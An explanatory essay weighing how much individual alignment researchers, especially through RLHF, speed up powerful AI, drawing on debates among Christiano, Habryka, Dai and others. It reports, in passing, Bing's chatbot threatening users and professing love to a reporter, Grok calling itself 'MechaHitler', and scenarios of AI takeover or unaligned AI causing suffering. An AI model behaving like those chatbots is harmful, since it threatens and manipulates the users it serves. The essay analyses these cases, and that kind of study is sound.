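# How much individual alignment researchers speed up AI, and what abstaining changes

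## The question and the quantities it turns on

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid harmful behaviour. Most alignment researchers hope to make AI safer, but their work can also make AI more useful and so bring forward the deployment of powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. People disagree about how much of that speed-up to attribute to any one researcher, since others might soon have done similar work.

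The dispute often comes up over a job. Suppose an AI company offers a researcher a post on its alignment team. She thinks the world is unready for powerful AI, fears that her work would hasten it, and is inclined to say no. A friend tells her that the company has plenty of other applicants, so her refusal would change only who is hired. The friend could be right about how the company would fill the post, but that wouldn't make her fear about the effect of alignment work on AI any less reasonable.

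### How safety work makes a product easier to sell

The standard example of her fear is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. A model with further training, including RLHF, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

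*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that became standard. The team, at the AI company OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to a range of prompts, then trained the company's model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The team used these rankings to train a separate "reward model", which gives each answer a score predicting how much a person would like it. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

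Jan Leike, one of the project's two leaders, described the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When prompted to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT's answer was that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

Customers will pay for that difference. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, and between models of equal size they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. The extra training also took little computing, with 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest InstructGPT against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment looked like better value than building a larger model. OpenAI's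 *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the new models were the default for outside developers, and that this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

Spillover is the part of alignment work that also makes AI systems more capable or easier to sell. In InstructGPT, the safety benefit and the spillover are hard to separate. On tasks that required working only from a given text, such as summarising it, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). This is a step towards the honest AI that safety researchers want, and it also makes the model more useful to businesses, which need summaries they can trust.

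RLHF may have added little real ability. OpenAI said something close to this: the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users could hardly draw out with prompts. If so, the spillover is smaller, but it still exists. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says this kind of work is less likely than building larger models to speed up powerful AI directly. It adds that such work makes for good products, which attract investment that can pay for faster fundamental progress.

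Researchers call the performance a model loses through alignment training an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high one, and they reduced theirs by mixing a little of GPT-3's original training data back in. If companies prefer methods that have a low alignment tax or improve the product, the alignment work that reaches deployed systems will tend to have the most spillover. A researcher who wants her results used cannot easily avoid this selection effect.

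It is less certain how far the pattern extends beyond RLHF. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, an essay addressed to technical researchers, argues that alignment advances "almost always" bring powerful AI closer, because companies immediately use the ability to make AI do what they want in their products and internal programming tools. It also argues that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, speeds up AI because developers who understand their systems build faster. The essay relies on its author's long observation of the field and offers no measurements. Its argument fits RLHF well but fits poorly with a theorem about idealised agents, which no company has a use for. 80,000 Hours takes a milder view, expecting safety jobs at AI companies to speed things up less than most other jobs there, and guessing that much alignment research lowers risk on balance even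 when it hastens AI.

Lambert explains that RLHF is now only one of several stages in finishing a model. The line between alignment and capabilities work has also blurred from the capabilities side. In the 2026 discussion of *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, the post's defenders argue that current models are aligned enough for ordinary capabilities work to make them better assistants in alignment research, and that the spillover from their own work is small compared with its benefits.

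### Counterfactuals, replacement and dates

None of this yet measures what one researcher adds, which depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the person, organisation or choice in question. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and revives the victim, but damages the victim's spine. The bystander saved a life in one sense, but the paramedics would have saved it without the injury, so the difference the bystander made was the damaged spine.

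Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if a given person had not. The entry on it at the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, uses an example from Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, in which a surgeon performs a hundred life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have held the post and performed many of them, so the surgeon's contribution is smaller than a hundred lives. The researcher's friend applies the same reasoning to a harm.

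Research differs from surgery because a patient needs the operation today, while a discovery that one person fails to make can still be made later. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the early alignment work on it must have been neutral on balance. The reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. It added that by the critic's logic, building ever larger language models would also be neutral, because someone was bound to do it.

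The reply seems right, and it makes the argument one about timing. The date shift is how much earlier powerful AI is deployed because of someone's work, after allowing for replacement. It is usually shorter than the head start on the work itself. If the researcher invents a training method that another laboratory would have found a year later, that does not mean powerful AI arrives a year sooner. Without the method, much of the other work towards powerful AI would have gone ahead during that year, and some people would have used a cruder substitute. The date shift includes only the delay to progress that depended on the method.

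### Four questions in one

Abstention means declining to do alignment work, alone or as a group, to avoid speeding up AI. The case for it depends on four separate questions, which people tend to confuse when they argue about it.

*Does a refusal leave fewer researchers?* It may, contrary to the friend's assumption. 80,000 Hours observed in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that a skilled job often stays empty when someone turns it down, because the employer can't find a suitable substitute. It later made a similar point about AI companies, whose high salaries and fast hiring suggest that they are short of talent. It added that an offer is some evidence that the person would do the job better than the next candidate, so if the job is harmful, that person may do more harm in it. How employers and applicants respond to one another is a question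 for labour economics, and the answer may well differ from job to job.

Having fewer alignment researchers must slow alignment research to some extent, though perhaps not in proportion. People working on the same problem at the same time get in each other's way or repeat each other's results. If a team's experiments are waiting for computer chips, another researcher will not shorten the wait by much. The effect on when advanced AI arrives also depends on which research is lost, because only research that spills over into AI capabilities affects that date.

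*Does slower research delay deployment?* This depends on what a company does when an alignment problem is unsolved. It may hold the system back because customers find it unreliable or its own leaders do not trust it, in which case less alignment research means a later release. If the company would release the system regardless, a researcher who abstains does not delay the release and makes the released system less safe.

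*Is the delay good?* The usual argument for delay is that it gives everyone more time to reduce the risks. 80,000 Hours accepts this argument but gives two reasons against delay. First, computing power may keep accumulating during a delay, so that progress is more abrupt when it resumes and leaves less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Second, if an unusually careful company slows down, its less careful rivals gain ground.

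The date shift from one refusal is then, roughly, a product:

researchers lost × progress lost per researcher × delay per unit of progress lost

If any factor is close to zero, so is the delay, however large the others are. The friend's remark about applicants would therefore be decisive if it were strictly true, but not if the post would sometimes stay empty. Judging the refusal also requires multiplying the delay by the value of each day of delay, which may be negative, and separately counting any safety the lost research would have provided.

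A person can also refuse the job for reasons that don't depend on these numbers. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist named George who objects to chemical and biological weapons and can have a job developing them. If he turns it down, someone else will do the work. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's happiness, seems to require George to accept. Williams thought that was wrong, because people are responsible for their own actions in a way they aren't for anyone else's. Anyone who agrees won't be persuaded to take a job by the argument that someone else would do it anyway. The parallel with the alignment job is loose, however, because George would be making weapons, whereas the researcher would be trying to make AI safer, and the harm she fears would come mostly from what her employer did with her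 results.

### Why a concern with suffering complicates the answer

So far, a good outcome has meant that humanity avoids a catastrophe and goes on to flourish. But people with suffering-focused ethical views give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. They worry especially about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has yet happened on Earth.

They may doubt that alignment helps. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimated a roughly 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness. People might carry wild animals, most of which die young and painfully, to other planets. They might run vast simulations containing minds that can suffer, or build AI systems containing smaller programs that can themselves feel something like pain.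 Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that harnessed much more of it could run far more minds. Total suffering would probably rise unless it were very rare among those minds. An AI that faithfully did what people wanted could bring all this about. An almost aligned AI might be worse, for example if it tried to create as many happy minds as possible but had a faulty idea of happiness.

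Failed alignment would not be safe either. Tomasik expects that an AI that cares only about making paperclips would still experiment on sentient creatures and might run its factories with robots that can suffer. Some unaligned AIs would cause more suffering than a humane one, and others would cause less. The 70% estimate is a personal judgement, not the output of a model, and it leaves about a 30% chance of the opposite result. On a suffering-focused view, it is therefore debatable whether alignment research does good on balance.

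Faster AI progress raises a different worry about value lock-in, the point after which the values guiding the future become very hard to change. Powerful AI might cause lock-in, because a system that controls the future and keeps its goals stable could pursue them for an extremely long time. Faster progress leaves less time to get a concern for suffering included among those goals before lock-in, though extra time helps only if somebody uses it for that purpose. Tomasik expects that some people will develop the technology whatever its critics do, and that these people will end up with most of the world's power and a strong wish to colonise space. He therefore prefers bargaining with them to opposing them.

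Two people can therefore agree exactly on how much a researcher would shift the arrival of powerful AI, yet disagree about whether the shift matters, or even whether it is a loss. Suppose both think her work would bring powerful AI forward by the same small amount. One believes that safety research is running late and needs every day it can get, and so advises her to refuse the work. The other advises her to accept it, because he fears a stockpile of unused computing power more than an early start. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* allows for both views because it rejects the assumption that whatever speeds up AI must make humanity less safe. Its example is the same stockpile, which powerful AI could abruptly exploit if it were invented too late.

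## The view that one researcher brings AI forward by days at most

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and ran the team that made it ready for products. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that safety researchers cause only a small part of AI progress, and that RLHF was not a major exception. In a footnote he added much later, he guessed that his work had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

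Christiano never expected RLHF to solve alignment by itself. He was interested in more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. These methods also train a model on human judgements, which are slow and costly to collect, so he wanted to get the simplest version working first. His first attempt with a language model, in 2017, didn't look promising enough to expand. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left, and some of the team went on to apply RLHF to OpenAI's products.

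### Why the share should be small

Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, so they would account for only a small fraction of its progress even if they contributed at the same rate as everyone else. Christiano expects their rate to be lower because they aren't trying to speed AI up. When they find a project that would greatly improve a model, they have usually come across it while looking for something else, whereas capabilities researchers search for such projects directly.

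He adds that simultaneous effort in AI research has diminishing returns. As an illustration, if progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers, losing 1% of them would slow it by only about 0.5%.

One critic objected in the comments that progress is far easier to make on capabilities than on alignment. Christiano replied that capabilities progress would then be easy for capabilities researchers too, so safety researchers' share of total capabilities progress would stay about the same.

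Tomasik had already applied similar reasoning to a whole organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was one of the first groups to work on AI safety, and it was publishing mostly formal mathematics of a kind that AI developers rarely use. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Tomasik suggested that one of MIRI's motives was to avoid speeding up unsafe AI, as it might by building real systems. He thought slower progress towards human-level AI was probably better on balance. But in a passage from late 2014 or early 2015, he doubted that avoiding a speed-up was "hugely important given MIRI's small size", though he thought it mattered to some degree.

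However, a group's size is only a rough guide to its influence. A few people who find the right method can matter more than a large department, and an argument from averages can't rule out that RLHF was such a method. Christiano accepts this and says the details of a particular case can overturn his general expectation.

### Whether RLHF was an exception

Christiano gives two reasons to think RLHF was less of an exception than it looks. One is that companies could instead have used only the first stage of the InstructGPT method, which trains a model to imitate good answers written by people. He thinks this works nearly as well as RLHF, and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. The contractors' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 doesn't show how much RLHF added beyond imitation, because GPT-3 had received neither stage of the extra training.

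John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, has given some support to this claim. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he discussed whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT by training one of OpenAI's models themselves. He thought they could have come fairly close without reinforcement learning, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. People would have had to edit the model's own answers, train it on the edited versions and repeat this several times. He called this "non-trivial" and a bit closer to reinforcement learning than plain imitation is. So there was a substitute for reinforcement learning, but it needed more work than Christiano's remark about imitation suggests, and a company might have taken some time to get it right.

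Christiano's other reason is that somebody else would almost certainly have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. His team worked on it "before it was a big deal commercially". As language models improved, making them follow instructions became worth more money, so more people had a motive to find out how.

This also explains how Christiano can claim credit for the work while denying that it did much harm. He argues that the early start on RLHF helped safety researchers straight away, because they could begin on harder problems, but was worth little to companies until later. This answers the objection that, if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, starting early should have brought forward the commercial benefits as well as the safety ones.

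The safety half of that answer is weaker than he had hoped. He concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't go well with models as capable as GPT-3. He had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with much smaller models, and was wrong about the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models. He calls this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. It doesn't increase the estimate of how far his work brought AI forward, but it reduces the safety benefit to weigh against that acceleration.

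### Checking the few days

In the footnote, Christiano guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI during those years, but not among the top 10, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and "perhaps cut down timelines to powerful AI by a few days". His estimate covers both RLHF and his part in OpenAI's early training of language models. Including the language model work matters because he thinks the strongest argument that people worried about safety did harm is that they helped to train language models at all.

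He doesn't show how he got from the percentage to the days, but multiplication gives the same answer. The four years from 2017 to 2020 contain 1,461 days, and 0.3% of that is about 4.4 days. With 0.2% the answer is about three days, and with 0.5% it is about a week.

The ranking is also compatible with the percentage. If Christiano ranked hundredth and everyone above him contributed at least 0.3%, the top hundred would account for at least 30% of progress, and if he ranked eleventh, the top eleven would account for at least 3%. Either leaves plenty for the thousands of others in the field. This is only a rough check, because individual contributions needn't add up to 100%. If two people would each have made the same discovery without the other, both may have contributed nothing by this measure.

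The multiplication is valid only if a head start of 4.4 days in 2020 is still 4.4 days when powerful AI arrives. The head start could easily shrink. If the field later moves twice as fast, the same progress takes 2.2 days. If progress comes to depend on the supply of computer chips, having a method a few days earlier may make no difference.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that the head start could grow instead, because progress is often exponential until a line of research runs out. A small early step can therefore have large consequences later. A graph in the reply shows two curves moving further apart after one gets a slight early push.

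On an exponential curve, an early lead grows when measured in capability but stays the same when measured in time. If a measure of capability doubles every year, raising it by 1% today puts it about five days ahead. Ten years later, the difference in capability is about a thousand times larger, but the lead is still about five days. The lead in time grows only if the early step also makes later progress faster, for instance by attracting investment.

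That could have happened with RLHF. The multiplication would miss it, because it counts only the speed-up during Christiano's years at OpenAI, and InstructGPT and ChatGPT were released after he left. Oliver Habryka, who argued with him at length under the post, thought most of the damage came from the money that followed ChatGPT. If Christiano got his estimate of a few days by multiplying, he left this later effect out. If he included it, he must have thought it was small, and the close match with the multiplication is a coincidence.

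The figure should be much lower for most alignment researchers than for Christiano, because few of them are among the 100 most influential people in AI. If the researcher with the job offer had a tenth of his effect, four years of her work would bring powerful AI forward by less than half a day.

Conjecture warns that these speedups add up if every alignment researcher reasons this way. A hundred people with Christiano's influence, each adding 4.4 days, would bring powerful AI forward by more than 14 months. This is a good reason not to apply his figure to the field as a whole. But a hundred researchers also do a hundred people's worth of safety work. If the benefit of each person's work outweighs the harm of the speedup, the same is true of the whole group, unless the harm grows faster than the benefit.

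### How much later others would have done it

Christiano calls his numbers wild guesses and says there is room for debate in either direction. He is also estimating the harm done by his own work. He knows better than most what OpenAI would have done without him, but he can hardly be neutral about whether he spent four years making the world more dangerous. Conjecture would demand far more evidence from anyone in this position. Investors, journals and the press all reward advances in capabilities, so people will find plausible arguments for pursuing them more easily than they find the counterarguments.

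Some suspicion is reasonable, and is a reason to consider larger numbers. If Christiano underestimated his effect by a factor of ten, he brought powerful AI forward by about six weeks. That would be a large effect for one person, but much less than the years by which many forecasts of powerful AI differ.

A better test is how long RLHF would have taken without the early safety work. Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 that RLHF was a natural thing to do and was going to happen at some point, so his work on it was "mostly a case of acceleration". That implies there would have been some delay without it, but the commercial argument doesn't show how long.

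Some evidence points to a long delay. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. If so, they would not have tried it themselves any time soon. Conjecture adds that few researchers worked at the frontier in those years, and that they felt little market pressure before ChatGPT. Its reply also cites chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, as a useful idea that spread slowly. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew about it for a few years before it became widely known and AI companies began training their models to do it.

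When Christiano had to name someone who would have done the work, he named Schulman, an expert in reinforcement learning. Schulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he moved his team to language models only after GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Irving's team had started in 2018. With Schulman as the replacement, work on RLHF for language models might have begun about two years later. His team could have caught up somewhat, since it would have had better models from the start. Schulman was also at OpenAI, so his readiness to do the work is weak evidence about what other companies would have done.

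If a two-year delay to RLHF would have delayed powerful AI by 4.4 days, then only about 0.6% of the progress in those two years depended on having RLHF. That is believable for 2018 to 2020, when RLHF was still a research project, but harder to believe for a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT, unless a substitute would have worked almost as well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Christiano, who was estimating his personal effect. Irving was keen to work on RLHF and language models anyway, so removing Christiano alone would probably have delayed RLHF by less than two years.

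### What a few days are worth

Christiano says a few days is in some sense a big acceleration for one person, and that it would be wrong to write it off. But he thinks the world lost little by having a week less to reduce the risks from AI in 2018, when few people were doing anything about them. He also expects faster progress later to cancel part of any delay, and told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this catch-up would probably cancel half to two-thirds of a one-year slowdown starting in 2023.

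He still thought that slower AI development was good on balance, because governments and the public needed time to prepare. He defended alignment research because he expected it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover significantly before it had sped up AI by as much as a year.

Losing a day probably matters more now than when Christiano did the work. In 2019 he put the chance that AI would transform the world by 2040 at roughly 25 to 30%, so a few days were a tiny part of the time he expected to remain. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from November of that year, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, wanted AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

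A researcher who joins an AI company on that timetable has much less time to speed anything up. Even if she matched Christiano's 0.3%, a year of work would bring powerful AI forward by about one day. But that day would be lost while companies are trying to secure their systems and governments are deciding what to require of them, and losing it could easily matter more than losing a week in 2018.

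## The view that safety work removes what holds deployment back

Christiano's estimate of a few days starts from the small size of the safety community. But even a small community could have a large effect if companies were waiting for one particular thing and safety researchers supplied it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thinks RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, argues more generally that safety problems are the obstacle to deployment, because leaders won't release a system whose faults they can see.

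### What made ChatGPT succeed

In the comments under Christiano's post, Habryka argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so it deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

He also denied that anyone else was about to do the same work. In the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, he wrote, no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system. He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually closer to two and a half years, from mid-2020 to November 2022, which helps his argument. Before ChatGPT, defenders of RLHF had told him it couldn't be an important commercial bottleneck, because if it were, people who cared only about capabilities would already have been working on it.

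Christiano disagreed about why ChatGPT succeeded. OpenAI had offered developers text-davinci-002, which was trained only to imitate good answers, and later a model trained with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen between them showed modest differences. He gave more weight to OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and make it easy for them to try. People also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and he expected them to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so on this view ChatGPT started the excitement only a few months early.

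Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, supports part of this account. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, he says the team started from the same language model as InstructGPT and used a similar method, with some conversational data added. OpenAI hadn't pitched the earlier models to the public. ChatGPT therefore differed from GPT-3 in several ways, and Habryka was wrong to treat RLHF as almost the only difference.

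RLHF may still have mattered. One commenter tried conversing with text-davinci-002 and was unimpressed, but thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out. Since text-davinci-002 had no RLHF, the lack of public excitement about it is weak evidence that RLHF didn't matter.

### From ten billion dollars to weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought this was unreasonable. Many other things had also affected investment, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions at Google and better computer chips. He argued that if each were credited with an effect that large, together they would explain a thousand times as much variation as there actually was.

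He asked Habryka how large he thought the total was. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could swing by about half from year to year, and that new products accounted for about half of that swing, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of this, which seemed right to Habryka for the most successful AI product in years.

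Christiano had been thinking of a narrower total. Once he saw the $10 billion as an increase of 2–5%, he was willing to accept it.

He also corrected his own objection, because the variances must add up to 100%, not the sizes of the effects. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically varies from its average. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, its variance is 100 squared, or 10,000. An independent cause that moves investment by $10 billion in either direction contributes 10 squared, or 100. A hundred such causes would therefore account for all of the variance, even though their effects add up to $1,000 billion, because in any one year some raise investment while others lower it.

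The correction helps Habryka more than either man said, because it shows he had been defending a much bolder claim about ChatGPT than he needed to. With a swing of $100 billion, half the variance is 5,000, and ChatGPT's contribution of 100 is 2% of that instead of 20%. With a swing of $250 billion, it is about 0.3% instead of 8%. The calculation assumes that the causes are independent, but ChatGPT and the language model it was built on are not.

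Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high because four large companies spending $50 billion each would each have to hire about 55,000 people. The commenter guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion combined. A smaller total would make an extra $10 billion harder to believe, but also more important if it was real.

The two men then estimated how much sooner the extra money would bring powerful AI. Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2–5% might bring it forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. A rough calculation supports the one-year figure. A year with 2–5% more investment would gain 7–18 days if progress were proportional to investment, and about half that if progress grew with the square root of investment. Taking everything into account, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed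 powerful AI by one to four weeks.

Habryka's estimate was 8–16 weeks, compared with Christiano's one to two. Much of the difference arises because Habryka counted each dollar of investment that followed ChatGPT three to five times. He thought this money would go more directly towards powerful AI than most AI investment, which also pays for ordinary applications. Multiplying Christiano's estimate by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka went higher because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and because he expected the extra investment to lead to further investment.

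These estimates are guesses multiplied by other guesses, but Habryka and Christiano ended up closer than the start of their argument suggested. Habryka said his figure wasn't enormously far from Christiano's.

Habryka and Christiano still disagreed about how much of the shift was due to alignment research. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least 4–8 weeks. That is far more than Christiano's estimate of a few days, though it covers the work of a whole team and others who built on it. Christiano thought training on good examples of dialogue would have had nearly the same effect, in which case RLHF's share was close to zero. Their disagreement about RLHF therefore depends mainly on how well other methods could have replaced it.

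Habryka worried less about the weeks than about ChatGPT having drawn in Google and Microsoft. He considered them less careful than the companies then leading the field, and he worried that their involvement would make AI harder to regulate.

### Bing's chatbot as a test of the substitutes

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which Microsoft had called Sydney during development, wrote threats to some users and told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him. About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges.

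Habryka saw this as evidence for his side. He relied on an analysis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had inferred from the rushed schedule and the chatbot's behaviour that Microsoft had trained it on sample conversations without using RLHF. If so, Microsoft had used the next best method. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

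Another participant accepted that Microsoft had trained the chatbot poorly, but thought a company could do much better without RLHF. For example, the chatbot often repeated itself, unlike text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, neither of which had RLHF. Habryka agreed that bad data might be the cause, but offered to bet that more training of the same kind would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

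Gwern had also guessed that the chatbot used an unfinished version of GPT-4. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing had been using an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI had warned Microsoft that putting an inadequately trained version into Bing could produce strange answers, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*.

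A Microsoft manager who publicly described the chatbot's safety training mentioned fine-tuning and filters but not RLHF. On 1 March, the executive running the project wrote that its new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". These statements fit Habryka's prediction, but they don't prove that Microsoft used no RLHF in the original version.

Even if Bing's chatbot had no RLHF, it was a poor test of what RLHF alone contributes. It used a different language model from ChatGPT's, one that was unfinished, and it could search the web, where it might find news stories about its own outbursts. Microsoft had also prepared the launch in a hurry. The episode suggests that a rushed company couldn't match ChatGPT with a quick round of imitation, but it is much weaker evidence about what a company could do with more time.

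"Economically unviable" was also too strong. Microsoft kept the chatbot running and later raised the limit to 30 exchanges. Capping conversation length was one of the crude fixes Christiano expected companies to fall back on, and it kept the product available while Microsoft improved it.

Schulman recalls that a substitute for RLHF would have needed several rounds of edited answers. This also suggests that, without RLHF, companies would probably have needed some extra months to build a chatbot as good as ChatGPT. Much of the investment would still have come, but months later, so even 4–8 weeks looks high for RLHF's share of the date shift.

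### Problems that leaders can see

Microsoft launched its chatbot despite a warning from the company that built the underlying model. Dai's argument holds only if leaders are more cautious than that about at least some problems.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow deployment while it appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy an AI without solving it. Dai treats the two as separate categories for simplicity, but acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree.

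If leaders wait to deploy until the legible problems appear solved, anyone who helps solve those problems brings deployment forward. That leaves less time to work on the illegible problems, which don't hold deployment back. Dai concludes that working on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may even do harm, much like working on capabilities.

This view doesn't depend on spillover. Even a safety method that made AI neither more capable nor more pleasant to use would speed up deployment if leaders had been waiting for it. Habryka's argument, by contrast, is about a method that helped make a better product.

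Dai's examples of legible problems include AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons or expresses a wish to exterminate humanity. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, since most people won't recognise a good example as a real problem. Dai later listed several, including the danger that the power AI gives people will corrupt their values.

Dai advises researchers to make illegible problems legible, which should be almost as good as solving them, because leaders would then wait for a solution. Dai suggests that researchers who succeed consider moving on, since further work on the same problem may start to do harm if other illegible problems remain. Dai had the idea after hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field, but felt bad about the news and tried to work out why.

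The argument doesn't include an estimate of how far the release date moves, which depends on what else is holding the release back. Suppose a company must solve three legible problems before release, and is working on them at the same time. They will take six, nine and twelve months. Solving the nine-month problem sooner doesn't change the release date. Solving the twelve-month problem three months sooner brings the release forward by three months, but solving it even sooner doesn't help, because the company must still wait for the nine-month problem. If the AI itself won't be ready for fifteen months, solving all three problems sooner doesn't change the release date.

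### Objections to Dai's argument

Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI in July 2025, about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought competitive pressure would lead companies to deploy a system even if everyone could see that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

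Dai replied that the argument still works if "legible" is replaced with "actually likely to gate deployment". With that change the argument holds, but it is much narrower because it no longer covers problems that leaders can see but would ignore.

Carlsmith's job may involve a problem of that kind. He works on Anthropic's model spec, a document describing how its AI should behave. One reader thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because the spec wasn't good enough, and argued that without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and with a worse spec. That seems right, since a company always has some version of the spec it can use.

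Dai anticipated the objection, based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem before a less legible one. For example, making today's models follow instructions might teach researchers what they need to know to align much more capable systems. In reply, Dai would question how much the harder work depends on the easier work and how promising Christiano's methods for the harder problem are. Dai would also ask Christiano to consider even less legible problems, which might be safer and more valuable to work on.

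Christiano's experience gives Dai some support, because most of the follow-up work to RLHF didn't go well with the models of the time. But another version of the objection is harder to answer. The reader who discussed Carlsmith's job argued that the most valuable time to work on a danger is just before AI becomes capable of causing it, when researchers can demonstrate the problem and test solutions. Those demonstrations also make the problem legible, so researchers who followed Dai's advice might abandon it just as they became able to solve it. When comparing legible and illegible problems, Dai assumes they are equally tractable, which they often won't be.

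A different reader was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the usual case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI also does harm only if people deploy it too early or fail to secure it. The reader replied that capabilities researchers are at least building the dangerous thing directly. The reader still agreed with much of Dai's conclusion, but on the different grounds that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example.

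### Whether visible problems have delayed releases

Several releases since 2025 bear on the claim that leaders wait. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that it planned to let anyone download. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The delay, described as indefinite, lasted less than a month. xAI, by contrast, released its next model, Grok 4, that July within days of the "MechaHitler" episode.

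In June 2026, OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 while government officials reviewed its possible cybersecurity risks. The White House cleared the launch some weeks later, after technical tests and talks with the company, DW reported.

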